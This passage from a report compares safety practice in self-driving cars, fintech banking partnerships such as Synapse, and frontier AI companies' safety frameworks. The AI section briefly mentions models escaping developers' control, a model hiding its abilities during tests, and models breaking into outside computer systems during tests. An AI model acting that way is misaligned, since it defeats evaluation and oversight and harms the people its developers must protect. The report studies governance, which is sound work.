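Waymo also makes a safety case before it releases new software. It breaks down the possible hazards, sets criteria the system must meet, and checks the evidence against them. The assessment covers the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how Waymo runs the service. Waymo uses its crash statistics to check this process after the cars are in use, and says they are not meant to establish what level of safety is acceptable. On this point Waymo agrees with the safety engineers who doubt that a clean record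 is enough.

But the operator of a North Sea oil platform has to submit its safety case to a regulator, whereas Waymo itself decides whether new software is ready. Waymo does report one outside audit, of the programme through which staff remotely advise its cars in confusing situations. It says the auditor found that the programme conformed to the industry's best practice.

### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, Waymo's cars started driving past such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to new software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car would stop for a bus, then set off again because the software wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus. Cruise's car had also moved off after its collision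 to avoid blocking traffic.

The feature that made Waymo's cars make way for buses was older and had not caused this problem before, so tens of millions of earlier miles did not show how it would behave with the new software. Littlewood and Strigini feared this kind of problem in systems that keep changing. Waymo's published crash rates do not reveal such changes either, because they pool every version of the software.

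Waymo's monitoring detected the first case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, the same month NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes of school buses, five of them after Waymo had said its updates would fix the problem. In one case a student was still in the road. The authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, but it declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January 2026 the district had counted 23 passes, Education Week (2026) reported.

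At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that case, which occurred in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. A favourable audit of the remote assistance programme did not guarantee correct answers, and a software update that only made the car more likely to wait would not have helped.

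Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers break this law often enough that Waymo's safety board considered their rate of violations before deciding on the recall. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encounters, and crash statistics can't provide that, because an illegal pass that hits nobody is a near miss. Much of the evidence in this case came from outside the company, because the school buses carried cameras.

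On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the recall update. Atlanta's schools had recorded six incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The lack of citations would be encouraging if police and schools were watching as closely as before, but citations don't capture every violation.

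In its other 2026 recalls, Waymo gave up some service while it looked for a fix, which a company can do quickly when it owns the whole fleet. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving because the cars could enter closed construction zones at speed.

### Tesla's drivers and robotaxis

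Tesla took the opposite approach to self-driving, selling driver-assistance software to the public and making each owner responsible for watching the road. Its customers therefore do much the same job as Uber's operator in Tempe, but they are not employees whom the company can train or dismiss.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot system and reaching for a dropped phone when the car killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury put most of the blame on the driver but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. That October NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

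Tesla publishes crash rates for cars using its driver assistance, but those rates measure the software and a human supervisor together. They do not show how the software would perform alone, since they leave out crashes the driver prevented.

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla has to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA under the same order as Waymo. Waymo left its crash descriptions public, but in the reports published that year, NHTSA withheld Tesla's as confidential at the company's request. Outsiders could count Tesla's crashes but could not tell what the cars had done.

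NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The document lists no crashes, and the petition links to only three videos, which are too few to show how common the alleged speeding is. The agency is deciding whether to investigate.

### How Tesla certified the Cybercab

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that it met every applicable federal standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply to the car.

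Carmakers normally certify their own vehicles, as Tesla did with the Cybercab, but one standard requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab lacks. Tesla could have applied for an exemption, which would have limited it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, certified a similar vehicle itself in 2022. After a long dispute with NHTSA, it applied for an exemption and received it in summer 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

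Tesla's complaint about the rule is reasonable, since NHTSA itself plans to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. But the agency says existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them. A company that acts on a rule it expects next year is deciding for itself which current rules to follow.

NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests on 10 September. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes several of them. The agency asked whether Tesla had attached temporary controls to certify the car and then removed them, which could break a separate law against disabling required safety equipment. It asked which requirements Tesla had judged inapplicable, and why. It also demanded any evidence that the car did not comply, including tests that Tesla considered invalid. The last request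 is a good example of outside challenge, because a company making its own case has little reason to look for evidence against it.

Tesla answered under oath, as required, after obtaining an extension to 30 October. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of the answer is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA can therefore examine Tesla's reasoning, but the public still does not know which standards the company set aside.

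The federal standards do not cover the driving software, so even a complete answer would not settle the larger question of whether the Cybercab drives safely. Tesla could win the argument about the brake pedal without showing that the car can recognise a pedestrian.

### Method and disclosure

The two companies differ in method and disclosure. Waymo used paid employees to supervise its software, removed them one area at a time, and kept control of every car. Tesla had its customers supervise its software wherever they drove. Waymo's method made faults easier to contain, as its recalls show, but neither company asked pedestrians for their consent.

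Comparing how carefully the companies check their driverless software is harder, because Tesla has disclosed so little. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, the federal report number of each crash and the reasoning behind its safety case. Its school-bus recall report explains the fault in enough detail for an outsider to see what kind of mistake it was. The law makes recall reports public, so it would be unfair to compare that report directly with Tesla's confidential answer, but no law required Waymo to publish most of the other information.

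Tesla's secrecy counts slightly against it, because good results would help it with regulators and customers. But the secrecy does not prove that its robotaxis are dangerous, since Tesla may have trade secrets to protect and Waymo has an obvious commercial reason to publish good results.

Tesla could make a useful start with far fewer miles than Waymo has driven. Human drivers in Austin have about 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 18 million miles without one would show that Tesla's robotaxis were at least as safe by that measure. In September Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, according to Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026). If each drove about 1,000 miles a week, roughly what Waymo's cars average, they would reach 18 million miles in about ten months. Outsiders could check the result only if Tesla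 published the miles and let them read the crash reports.

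## What happens when a newcomer borrows a bank's safeguards? Financial technology companies

A financial technology ("fintech") company that wants to offer bank accounts can use a bank's safeguards, whereas self-driving car companies have to build most of their own. The fintech company designs the app and finds the customers, while a licensed bank holds the money. In May 2024 the failure of Synapse, a company that connected fintech companies to banks, locked tens of thousands of people out of their accounts. Many of them had believed the government insured their money.

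### What bank safety rules do

Capital rules make a bank's owners put their own money at risk. If a bank funds $100 million of loans with $90 million from depositors and $10 million from its owners, it can lose $10 million and still repay the depositors. Because the owners lose first, they have a reason to be careful.

Deposit insurance protects customers if the bank fails anyway. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The agency often arranges for another bank to take over the accounts. When regulators closed United Fidelity Bank of Indiana in November 2026, First Citizens agreed to acquire "substantially all" of its deposits and assets, according to PYMNTS's *First Citizens Acquires Collapsed Lender United Fidelity Bank* (2026).

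Record-keeping rules require a bank to know what it owes and to whom. The FDIC cannot pay depositors promptly without knowing who they are.

Banks must also verify their customers' identities, screen names against sanctions lists, and report suspicious payments. These checks mainly protect people outside the bank, such as victims of fraud, so a bank has less commercial reason to do them well, much as a carmaker has less reason to protect pedestrians than passengers.

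### Accounts without a licence

A fintech company can avoid the cost and delay of getting a banking licence by partnering with a bank. The bank, which is often small, gets deposits and fees. American law caps the debit-card fees of banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so a smaller bank can earn more from each purchase and share the income with the fintech company.

The arrangement is legal and, unlike regulatory entrepreneurship, does not depend on changing the law. The partner bank must still follow all the usual rules, but it often holds the customers' money in one pooled account "for the benefit of" them all and leaves another company to record how much belongs to each person. Deposit insurance can "pass through" a pooled account to the individual customers if the records show who they are and how much each one owns.

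The partner bank is supposed to act as an outside check on the fintech company. It can refuse new customers or end the contract, but it also earns money from the business it is checking.

### How Synapse failed

Synapse began operating in 2014 and eventually connected about 100 fintech companies to four banks. *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), filed by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives much of the history. In 2017 Synapse signed its first agreement with Evolve Bank & Trust. Customers gave instructions through an app, Synapse's software passed them to Evolve, and both companies kept records of the results.

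The two companies' records did not match. *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout* (Mikula, 2025) describes emails in which an Evolve employee was already discussing discrepancies of hundreds of millions of dollars with Synapse in November 2022. Such discrepancies can arise without a loss, for example when one side records a payment later than the other. But the CFPB says that by September 2023 at the latest, both companies knew Evolve was holding tens of millions of dollars less than it should have been.

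In 2023 Synapse also complicated the arrangement by offering fintech companies a "cash management program", which spread customers' money across several banks so that more of it would qualify for deposit insurance. A Synapse subsidiary moved about $650 million out of Evolve over several months. Evolve still handled these customers' debit cards and incoming wages, while a third bank, Lineage, sent their outgoing transfers.

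McWilliams (2024), in *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report*, explains that a customer's deposits could go into an account at one bank while withdrawals came out of an account at another, which made reconciling the records "both essential and difficult". Lineage said it discovered in the autumn of 2023 that Synapse had put about $60 million of customers' money into a reserve account that secured Synapse's own obligations to the bank. Lineage moved the money to an account for the customers' benefit and ended its contract with Synapse in March 2024.

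Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and proposed to sell its business for $9.7 million. The buyer insisted that Synapse and Evolve first settle their dispute and make up the missing money, but the two companies could not agree and the sale collapsed.

On 11 May Evolve lost access to the online dashboard that showed customers' balances and stopped all transactions. Lineage did the same. Customers could not use their cards, withdraw savings or receive their wages. Banking Dive reported that about 85,000 of them used Yotta, an app that offered savers the chance to win prizes.

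On 24 May the court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former chairman of the FDIC, as trustee of Synapse. The company had run out of money and dismissed its whole staff that day, so nobody was left to explain its ledger. McWilliams could not afford to rehire the staff or pay forensic accountants. According to her first report, customers were owed about $265 million and the banks held about $180 million, a shortfall of $85 million.

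### A small example

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each deposit $100 through an app. The $300 goes into a pooled account at Bank A, and a middleman like Synapse records who owns it. The middleman then moves Ana's and Ben's $200 to a pooled account at Bank B, but their debit cards still draw on Bank A.

Ben spends $40 with his card, and Bank A pays the shop. The middleman lowers Ben's balance to $60 but forgets to move $40 from Bank B to Bank A. Bank B now has $40 too much and Bank A has $40 too little, but no money is missing yet.

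Ben next withdraws $50 from Bank B. A software fault sends the payment twice, but the ledger records it only once.

| | Owed according to the ledger | Held by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A (Cara) | $100 | $60 |
| Bank B (Ana $100, Ben $10) | $110 | $100 |
| Total | $210 | $160 |

The whole $50 shortfall left through Bank B, but $40 of it appears to be at Bank A. The surplus from the forgotten transfer hides most of the loss at Bank B. Each bank could blame the other in good faith, and an investigator would need both banks' transactions as well as the ledger to find the cause.

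Someone also has to bear the loss. If each bank pays only the customers assigned to it, Cara gets $60 of her $100, while Ana and Ben share $100 of their $110. Splitting the loss in proportion to customers' balances would give everyone about 76 cents on the dollar, but the banks would first have to combine their money. Synapse's banks disagreed over a similar choice. AMG National Trust wanted to pay the customers on its own list in full, while Evolve suggested putting the subsidiary's cash into a single account and letting the trustee or the court divide it.

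Overdrafts can also hide a shortfall. If Ana has $100 and Ben is overdrawn by $20, the ledger total is $80. A bank holding $80 matches that total but cannot pay Ana in full until Ben repays the $20. Synapse's ledger contained negative balances, and the banks did not know how Synapse had decided which bank to assign each one to.

### Why deposit insurance did not pay

The FDIC pays when an insured bank fails, and none of Synapse's partner banks had failed. Synapse was not a bank, so its bankruptcy did not trigger the insurance. The insurance covers the risk that a bank cannot repay a deposit, but the dispute was about whether the banks held the deposits at all.

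Customers had good reason to misunderstand this. Nathan Flatt, who had saved about $10,000 with Yotta, told Banking Dive that an FDIC logo on the company's website had reassured him. *The 'FDIC illusion'* (Ryan, 2026) reported that consumers still trusted payment companies as much as banks, even when the companies lacked the same protection.

### Recovery and punishment

By December 2024 the banks had returned more than $191 million to customers. According to a later trustee's report published by Cravath (2024), McWilliams's law firm, that was 87 per cent of the $219 million they reported holding in May. These payments did not reduce the shortfall, which the trustee eventually put at $65 million to $95 million. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reported that she lacked the resources to establish the shortfall's cause or exact size.

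The loss was very uneven. Ren Lescault, another Yotta customer, told Banking Dive that he was still owed roughly $30,000 and had received $1.

Evolve Bank & Trust and Synapse still blame each other. In its *Update on Ledger Reconciliation and Release of End User Funds*, Evolve argues that Synapse's ledgers contradicted Synapse's own transaction data. Synapse's former chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, alleges that about $92 million went missing at Evolve. The brokerage industry's self-regulator has cited a discrepancy of about the same size at a bank that appears to be Evolve. That gives Pathak's figure some support, but the size of the discrepancy doesn't establish whose records are wrong.

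In August 2025 the CFPB sued Synapse for failing to keep adequate records, and the court approved a penalty of $1. The purpose of the token penalty was to let the bureau compensate victims from a fund of penalties that other companies had paid. In November the bureau allocated them $46,248,291, nearly all of the $47.3 million that was available two months earlier, according to CFPB (2026). If the true shortfall is between $60 million and $90 million, the allocation covers 51 to 77 per cent of it.

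The bureau had not yet begun taking claims in May 2026, according to the *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026) from the DFPI, the state's financial regulator. Mikula calculated that in earlier cases the first payment came an average of 682 days after the judgment. At that pace, Synapse's customers would get their first payment in July 2027, more than three years after they lost access to their money.

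California fined Yotta $1 million that month, the company's first penalty from any regulator. In July Lineage agreed to a consent order, a formal settlement with the FDIC (PYMNTS, *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order*, 2026). The Federal Reserve had already issued an order against Evolve in 2024.

Independent auditors did not stop any of this. Mikula found that they had approved Evolve's accounts for every year from 2021 to 2024. During one audit, Synapse's lawyer objected that Evolve's list of accounts included 113 that were missing from the daily data it sent Synapse, but the auditors still gave their approval. Todd Baker, a banking scholar at Columbia University, told Mikula that financial audits are not designed to catch this kind of risk.

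### Would better record-keeping rules have helped?

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed requiring banks that hold certain pooled accounts to have direct and continuous access to records of who owns the money, even if the company keeping the records goes bankrupt. JD Supra's *FDIC Proposes New Rule to Strengthen Recordkeeping for Third-Party Deposits* reports that banks would also have to reconcile those records every day. An executive would have to certify each year that the bank had complied.

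These requirements match the failures well. In the example, a daily check would have caught the forgotten $40 transfer before the second error hid it. Continuous access would have prevented the immediate cause of Evolve's freeze. But Evolve and Synapse knew about the shortfall for at least eight months before the accounts froze, so a rule would also have to require someone to act on a mismatch.

The proposal does not seem to have become a final rule. All five FDIC board members voted to advance it, but ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that two had reservations, including Travis Hill, who is now the agency's chairman. In November 2026 the board approved a different proposal on custodial deposits, to carry out part of a new housing law. Williams (2026), in *How the housing bill quietly helps out fintech, crypto*, had reported that technology companies might benefit most from that part of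 the law.

The FDIC is also discussing an organisation to certify technology companies that pass voluntary checks, according to *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026). This scheme, which resembles the classification of submersibles, could help small banks that cannot examine a supplier's software themselves, but a company like OceanGate could decline to take part.

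### Suspicious pandemic loans

Synapse is a single case, so it cannot show whether fintech companies are generally less careful than banks. The Paycheck Protection Program allows a broader comparison because fintech companies and traditional lenders offered the same loans. The US government created the program in 2020 to help small businesses pay their staff during the pandemic, and it would forgive the loans if businesses used them properly.

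Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched the programme's loan records for four warning signs: businesses missing from official registers, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with those the borrower had given to another relief programme. They tested the results against seven further measures.

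An early version of the study, from 2021, found at least one warning sign in about 1.8 million loans worth $76 billion, roughly 15 per cent of all the loans. Fintech lenders made about 29 per cent of the loans but more than half of the suspicious ones, so a fintech loan was at least 2.4 times as likely to be suspicious as a traditional one. The gap remained among similar loans in the same area and industry. Fintech lenders' rate of suspicious loans was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the programme, so they did not get better at screening as they gained experience.

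A warning sign does not prove fraud, since two honest businesses can operate from the same house. Fintech lenders also served many borrowers whom banks had turned away and whose paperwork may have been less orderly. But the same lenders had high rates on the various measures, which random paperwork errors would not explain. Some fintech lenders had low rates of warning signs, so automation did not make weak checks inevitable.

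In December 2022 the Democratic majority on a congressional subcommittee published *"We Are Not the Fraud Police"*, based on internal documents from several of the companies. It focused on Womply and Blueacorn, which passed applications to lenders and together handled nearly one in three of the programme's loans in 2021. Blueacorn received more than $1 billion in fees, spent less than 1 per cent of that on preventing fraud, and paid its owners nearly $300 million. The subcommittee chose companies that already looked suspect, so its report shows how checks failed but not how often.

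The government gave lenders little reason to check applications. It guaranteed the loans in full, let lenders rely on what borrowers told them, and in 2021 paid up to $2,500 for arranging a loan of $50,000 or less. A lender that rejected a suspicious application gave up the fee, even though it would usually have lost nothing by approving the loan. Banks faced the same incentives, but they had existing customers, established checks and regular inspections. This evidence supports both the view that old habits matter and the view that outside control does.

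Kabbage, one of the largest fintech lenders in the programme, agreed in 2024 to pay up to $120 million to settle allegations that included weak fraud checks. By then it was in bankruptcy, so the government had to claim alongside other creditors.

The programme also provides evidence in fintech lenders' favour. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found that Black-owned businesses got their loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their own processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses. Differences in fraud could not fully explain the results. Stricter checks might therefore have excluded honest borrowers along with dishonest ones, although the low rates of suspected fraud at some fintech lenders suggest that the conflict between preventing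 fraud and serving honest borrowers was not severe.

### Mortgages and lighter rules

Lenders that take no deposits face fewer rules than banks, and their share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, asked how much of this growth came from lighter regulation and how much from better technology.

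The study compared places where new rules affected banks more with places where they affected banks less. If banks in one county had to raise much more capital than banks in another, regulation should have reduced bank lending more in the first county. The study looked at four regulatory changes this way, including higher capital requirements and more lawsuits over mortgages. Each time, banks lent less where the burden had grown more, and non-bank lenders partly filled the gap.

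A mathematical model of the market then attributed about 60 per cent of the growth to regulation and about 30 per cent to technology. These shares depend on the model's assumptions and describe all non-bank lenders, of which fintech companies were a minority. Even so, they are a reason not to treat a newcomer's growth as proof that its methods are better, though they do not show that the loans were worse.

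Fintech lenders' share of the mortgage market grew from 2 to 8 per cent between 2010 and 2016. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) found that they processed applications about 20 per cent faster than other lenders, or around ten days, and coped better when applications surged. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many borrowers with small deposits, fintech loans defaulted about 25 per cent less often than similar loans from other lenders.

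This is strong evidence that the old procedures were slower than they needed to be. But house prices were rising for most of that period, which reduces defaults, so the study could not show how the loans would perform in a crash. Careful borrowers may also have preferred to apply online, which would have lowered defaults too.

Fintech mortgages were clearly faster, but not generally cheaper or easier to get. Buchak and colleagues found that fintech lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other non-bank lenders, or about $450 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. Customers seemed to be paying for convenience. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than others with the same credit risk. The gap was smaller at fintech lenders for some types and years of loan, and about the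 same for others. Fuster and colleagues found no sign that fintech lenders had concentrated on people who struggled to get credit elsewhere.

### Digital banks and customer checks

Some newcomers, mainly in Europe, got their own banking licences but still neglected customer checks as they grew. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling Bank £29 million in 2024, calling its sanctions screening "shockingly lax". Starling had grown from 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and for years it had checked their names against only a fraction of the sanctions list. It also opened more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after promising the regulator it would stop.

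In 2025 the regulator fined Monzo, a digital bank, £21 million. Monzo had accepted implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace and 10 Downing Street, and had signed up more than 34,000 high-risk customers despite an order not to. Germany's regulator acted more directly with N26, limiting it to 50,000 new customers a month in 2021 and keeping a limit in place until 2024. The FAA had restricted ValuJet's fleet for similar reasons.

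Established banks have paid much larger penalties. NatWest was fined £265 million in 2021 after it accepted about £264 million in cash from one business, some of it in bin bags. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. These cases show that decades of experience and a full set of rules don't guarantee good customer checks. They don't show whether established banks or newcomers have the worse record, because the size of a fine depends partly on the size of the bank.

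### Applying for licences

More American fintech companies now want to be regulated as banks. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks, conditionally granted five trust charters to digital-asset companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report* (2025). PayPal applied that month to open an industrial bank, a type of bank that a commercial company may own. In September 2026 the OCC gave conditional approval to OpenReserve, a start-up that had just raised $25 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenReserve Gets Nod to Launch ‘Bank That Never Closes’* (2026).

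Newcomers that apply for a banking licence after a disaster like Synapse's may be adopting established norms, as believers in those norms would expect, but they also have commercial reasons to apply. A full licence can give them cheap deposits and let them stop sharing income with a partner bank, and federal regulators have become friendlier to applications. The type of licence also matters, because a trust bank usually does not take insured deposits, and customers may not notice the difference.

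The Federal Reserve is also moving towards giving some fintech and cryptocurrency companies direct access to its payment system, but not all of a bank's privileges. Law360's *Fed's 'Skinny' Accounts Need Failure Safeguards, Critics Say* reports objections that the plan lacks adequate arrangements for companies that get into trouble. Synapse's bankruptcy supports the critics. A company that holds the only usable records needs enough money set aside to keep its systems running and pay a few staff after it fails.

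### Learning from losses that nobody sees

A shortfall in a pooled account can stay hidden for years, whereas engineers notice a rocket explosion at once. If the account holds 80 cents for every dollar owed, it can pay each withdrawal in full until customers have taken out 80 per cent of their money, and new deposits postpone the problem further. Thousands of successful withdrawals are therefore almost as likely with a shortfall as without one. The 3/*n* rule does not work here because it assumes that people notice failures when they happen.

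Financial losses are easier to repair than deaths because somebody can repay the money later, which is a good reason to allow more experiments in banking than in passenger submersibles. Most of what Synapse's banks held did reach customers. But repayment does not undo all the harm people suffer while they wait. According to the CFPB, people who had lost access to their savings could not pay for food, rent or medical care, and some reported thoughts of suicide.

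Compensation from a public fund also gives the companies responsible less reason to learn from their mistakes. Many of SpaceX's mistakes destroyed its own rockets, so it bore those losses itself. Synapse faced a penalty of $1 and could never have repaid its customers, because it had agreed to sell its whole business for less than a sixth of the lowest estimate of the shortfall.

Synapse began moving customers from Evolve into its new programme in October 2023, when both companies already knew that tens of millions of dollars were missing and had not agreed why. The unexplained shortfall was a good reason not to move customers, just as an unexplained prototype failure is a good reason not to put more people aboard. Synapse's customers still saw the balances they expected, so they had no reason to leave.

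## Which safety-engineering norms have frontier AI companies adopted?

Frontier AI companies wrote their own rules for the hazards that most worry them, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control, because no older industry had rules for those hazards. A fintech company, by contrast, can borrow a bank's safeguards. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve frontier AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which state what safeguards a model needs if it has certain abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six more companies that had promised a framework but not published one.

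The companies took many of their tools from safety engineering, and some have let outsiders look at the results. For example, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that four companies use internally.

| Norm | In an older industry | At a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A cannery lists the bacteria that could survive cooking | Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the steps that could lead to each (February 2025) |
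| Stated risk limit | NASA accepts no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing a crew | xAI drops the specific capability thresholds that were in its draft framework (August 2025) |
| Safety case | A North Sea oil company submits one to the regulator | Google DeepMind requires its own governance body to approve one before general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level (February 2025) |
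| Independent assurance | A classification society inspects a submersible | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI take part in METR's pilot (February to March 2026) |
| Incident reporting | Pilots report near misses to NASA | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into outside computer systems during tests (July and September 2026) |
| Authority to stop | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | OpenAI announces that it has paused parts of its own Astra model's development (August 2026) |

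In every row but the first, the older practice gives someone outside the company a formal role, but among the AI examples only the pilot assessment does.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025. They took their 65 criteria from an earlier proposal, led by their colleague Siméon Campos, that adapted risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: finding hazards, setting limits and measuring risk against them, reducing the risk, and governance (who decides and who checks).

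A company could score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. It got 0 per cent if its framework did not mention the subject, 25 per cent for sparse detail, and 100 per cent for an exemplary treatment. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

| | Finding hazards | Setting limits | Reducing risk | Governance | Overall |
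|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The Canadian company Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8 per cent. The last row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. That score is three times the median, so when a company calls a commitment impractical, a rival may well have already made it.

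The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, even though older industries offer ready models. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Uber's self-driving unit had no comparable post before the Tempe crash.

No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for unidentified kinds of hazard. The frameworks concentrate on a few known ones, chiefly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A company that works only from such a list is less likely to find an unforeseen hazard like the oxygen trapped in SpaceX's helium tank.

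These scores measure documents, and a company's practices can be better or worse than its documents. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual published report on them. A company could also score well with a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model, because the criteria reward having a process, not its quality. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, used a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead.

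SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest and published their reasons for every score. They did not score an airline or a reactor operator in the same way, so the median of 18 per cent does not measure how far AI companies lag behind older industries. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

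### Thresholds without risk limits

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. Anthropic, for instance, considers that automated research may become dangerous once AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Staff can use a threshold like this to judge when to start worrying, but it does not set the chance of disaster the company would then tolerate.

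A risk limit would let outsiders see what a company was assuming, even if they disputed the figures. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten competent groups a year try to build a weapon with a model's help, and each would have a 1 per cent chance of success if the model helped freely. The chance that at least one succeeds each year is then about 10 per cent. If the company will accept a yearly risk of no more than 1 in 1,000, its safeguards must stop about 99 per cent of the attempts. If testers find that the safeguards stop only 95 per cent, the yearly risk is about 1 in 200, five times the limit, and the company must improve them or withhold the model.

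The lack of such figures is the main complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI publishes the series as its authors' own views.

They argue that the companies list the dangers they can foresee, test for each, and plan safeguards against it. But the total risk also includes dangers nobody listed, abilities the tests missed, and safeguards that fail. A model that fails to show an ability in a test may still have it, since a user may later find a better way to draw it out, or the model may be hiding it. A company that continues without estimating these risks is in effect assuming they are small.

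Their best example is from March 2025, when Anthropic's policy promised a compelling case that no danger it had left unevaluated posed substantial risk. Anthropic also said that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, which makes the promised case very hard to support. Oil companies, by contrast, have procedures for documenting "unknown" risks, meaning those the organisation had not expected, and attaching a plan or a manager's signature to them.

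Collman and colleagues want companies to put numbers on all of this, even if some are guesses. Numbers can be misleading, as was the NASA managers' estimate that a shuttle flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. But Feynman could show how badly that estimate fitted the evidence only because the managers had stated it as a number.

The essay also argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with today's knowledge will most likely cause a disaster. Its criticism of the frameworks doesn't depend on this claim, since someone who put the chance at one in a thousand would still want to know the companies' own estimate. Some of its details are out of date because it relied on OpenAI's 2023 framework and a draft of xAI's. But Stelling and colleagues read later versions and also found that no company published probabilities for the hazards it had identified.

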